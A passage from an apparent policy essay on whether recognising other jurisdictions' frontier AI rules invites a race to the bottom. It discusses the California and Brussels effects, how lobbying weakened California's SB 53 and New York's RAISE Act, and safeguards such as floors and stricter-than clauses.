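The assumption of two identical countries also fits AI poorly, since American companies build most of the leading models. If the EU accepted American rules, American officials would decide how much risk Europeans should bear from products whose profits go mainly to the United States. In the model by Grossman and colleagues, governments want companies nearby because local goods are cheaper to deliver, whereas an AI model costs about the same to deliver anywhere. Governments still compete for data centers and research jobs, however.

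### The California and Brussels effects

Strict rules can also spread. *Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) calls this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car emissions. The California market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they developed cleaner cars. Building one kind of car was often cheaper than building two. Companies that had made the change also had a reason to ask their own governments for the same limits, which would burden competitors without the technology.

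The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect". Companies that must follow EU rules in Europe may follow them everywhere to avoid running separate systems, and other governments may then copy the rules.

The best evidence comes from cars. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) tracked when countries adopted emission limits at least as strict as the first comprehensive ones in Japan, the United States and Europe. Two countries had them by 1976 and 67 by 2009, including 36 developing countries. Saikawa attributes this race to the top to competition for exports. China adopted European limits in 2000 despite strong opposition from domestic companies, after carmakers that already had the technology lobbied for them. Exports also shaped Europe's own rules. Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed adopting the American limits, but France,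 which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed them.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission limits had stricter limits themselves. Foreign investment in a country's car industry also made stricter limits more likely. Earlier studies of trade and environmental rules had given mixed results, which Perkins and Neumayer attribute partly to data that combined all industries and all trading partners.

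The California effect is weaker outside product rules. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) studied what American states spent on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Much of this spending concerned factories. California can keep out cars with dirty exhausts, but it has much less power over clean cars made in polluting factories in other states.

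These studies did not test the effect of recognition agreements, and the mechanism they describe depends on a large market being able to refuse products. If California had accepted any car that met a weaker state's limits, carmakers would not have needed cleaner engines to sell there. Accepting weaker foreign rules therefore removes the pressure that spreads strict ones. A market can still accept test results from foreign laboratories without losing that pressure, as long as the laboratories test against its own limits.

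For AI, the California effect should be strongest where a developer can't easily treat one market differently from another. A company that strengthens the security of its model weights to satisfy the EU also protects those weights for Californians. But it can easily send a report to EU regulators without sending it to California's. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, so states are less likely to benefit from the EU's stricter rules without a legal requirement to share documents.

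### How California and New York weakened their bills

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, left out the ban but briefly included an audit requirement. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that an outside auditor check every year whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

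Lawmakers removed the audit from the bill on 5 September. Six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an analysis that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and other business groups wanted further changes.

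The July version would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, not only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use instead of publishing their assessments. They made the bill stricter in one respect, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

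New York's bill was originally stronger. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required yearly outside audits and banned deploying models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says they dropped the audits, the ban and the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the ban perhaps the most significant change.

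Copying California also added duties to New York's law. The amended act requires a report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the original did not. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of adopting California's 15 days. It also let its new oversight office consider further reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. New York could therefore move further ahead of California without new legislation. Illinois then enacted the kind of yearly audit that both other states had dropped, which a simple race to the bottom would not explain.

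### Lobbying, copying and recognition

In the numerical example, South loosens its rule to attract developers seeking approvals that also count in North. California and New York had no such incentive, since a developer couldn't avoid New York's audit by following California's rules.

Lobbying explains the changes better. The evidence is direct in California, where the committee's own analysis gives opposition as the reason, and more circumstantial in New York. CSIS reports that the audit faced "fierce opposition", and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) refers to "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The bill's sponsor issued that announcement and had an interest in presenting the law as a victory over powerful opponents. Hochul may also have wanted to match California because matching laws are easier for companies to follow.

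CSIS suggests that California's final text had a "lock-in effect", with New York's act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moving toward it. This resembles the California effect, except that California's law was milder than New York's original. Copying a large state can therefore lower standards as well as raise them, depending on which law becomes the model.

The same pattern appears across a wider group of rules. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU Code, international commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. CSIS calls these shared measures the "minimum common denominator" that the parties could accept, and doubts that they are enough. The overlap is unsurprising, since companies had already promised much of what the texts share.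 The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect produced the similarities and argues that the texts developed in parallel, with many of the same people and companies involved. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group drafting the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that California based SB 53 on. CSIS's account explains the resemblance well, but the companies' influence is the more likely reason the shared core is so modest.

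Recognition could still make lobbying more powerful, because opponents of a rule would need to win in only one jurisdiction. Companies that opposed audits had to persuade lawmakers in each state separately, and they failed in Illinois. If Illinois had been required to accept compliance with California's law, a developer could have avoided the Illinois audit anyway.

If two states recognize each other's laws, researchers could look for a race to the bottom by checking whether one of them later loosens its rules and then attracts more developers. They should also look at states outside the agreement. If those states loosen their rules just as much, lobbying or national politics would be a more likely cause than recognition.

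### Which safeguards would work

The numerical example shows the value of a floor, but governments will probably agree most easily on the measures they already share. A floor limited to those measures would leave out the Illinois audit and the EU's outside evaluations. The agreement should therefore let each side keep requiring more, especially on dangers such as biological weapons.

A minimum standard also needs enforcement. South could keep a $7 million test on paper while its officials approved developers that had spent $2 million. Jurisdictions would then still compete to lower standards, but through lax supervision, which is harder to see than a change in the law. Each side would need to inspect the other's work regularly, as the FDA and European inspectorates did before they relied on each other.

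A "stricter-than" clause, such as the states' condition that a federal rule be "substantially equivalent" or stricter, gives a jurisdiction less reason to loosen its rules. In the example, North would accept South's approval only while South required careful testing. If South switched to a quick check, its approval would no longer be valid in North. The developer would then need North's approval, which would also be valid in South, so South would lose the business it had hoped to win. North could also set the standard itself instead of negotiating a minimum.

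It is difficult to decide which of two rules is stricter. The EU Code requires more testing than California's law but less publication, so judging them only as a whole could hide a serious loss in one of these areas. Governments should compare the rules duty by duty and publish the comparison. Publishing it matters because the word "substantially" leaves room for an agency under political pressure to accept a weaker rule.

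Governments can also accept evidence from foreign tests but draw their own conclusions. North's officials could read the full record of South's tests and decide whether the model was safe enough. If this review cost $1 million, the total in the example would be $21 million, about the same as with the higher floor. South would gain little by making its tests easier, since North would reject weak evidence and ask for more.

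This is the safest choice for tests of dangerous capabilities, but North needs experts who can judge the evidence. A small state without them might do better with a stricter-than clause and help from a national institute.

An expiry date ends recognition unless its supporters can show that it still works, but it can't stop a race to lower standards that starts early in the term. If South loosened its rule in the first month of a three-year agreement, North could be exposed to the weaker rule for almost the whole term. A shorter term reduces that risk but gives developers less reason to rely on the agreement. Governments could combine a term of two or three years with a stricter-than clause, which ends recognition of a duty as soon as the partner weakens it.
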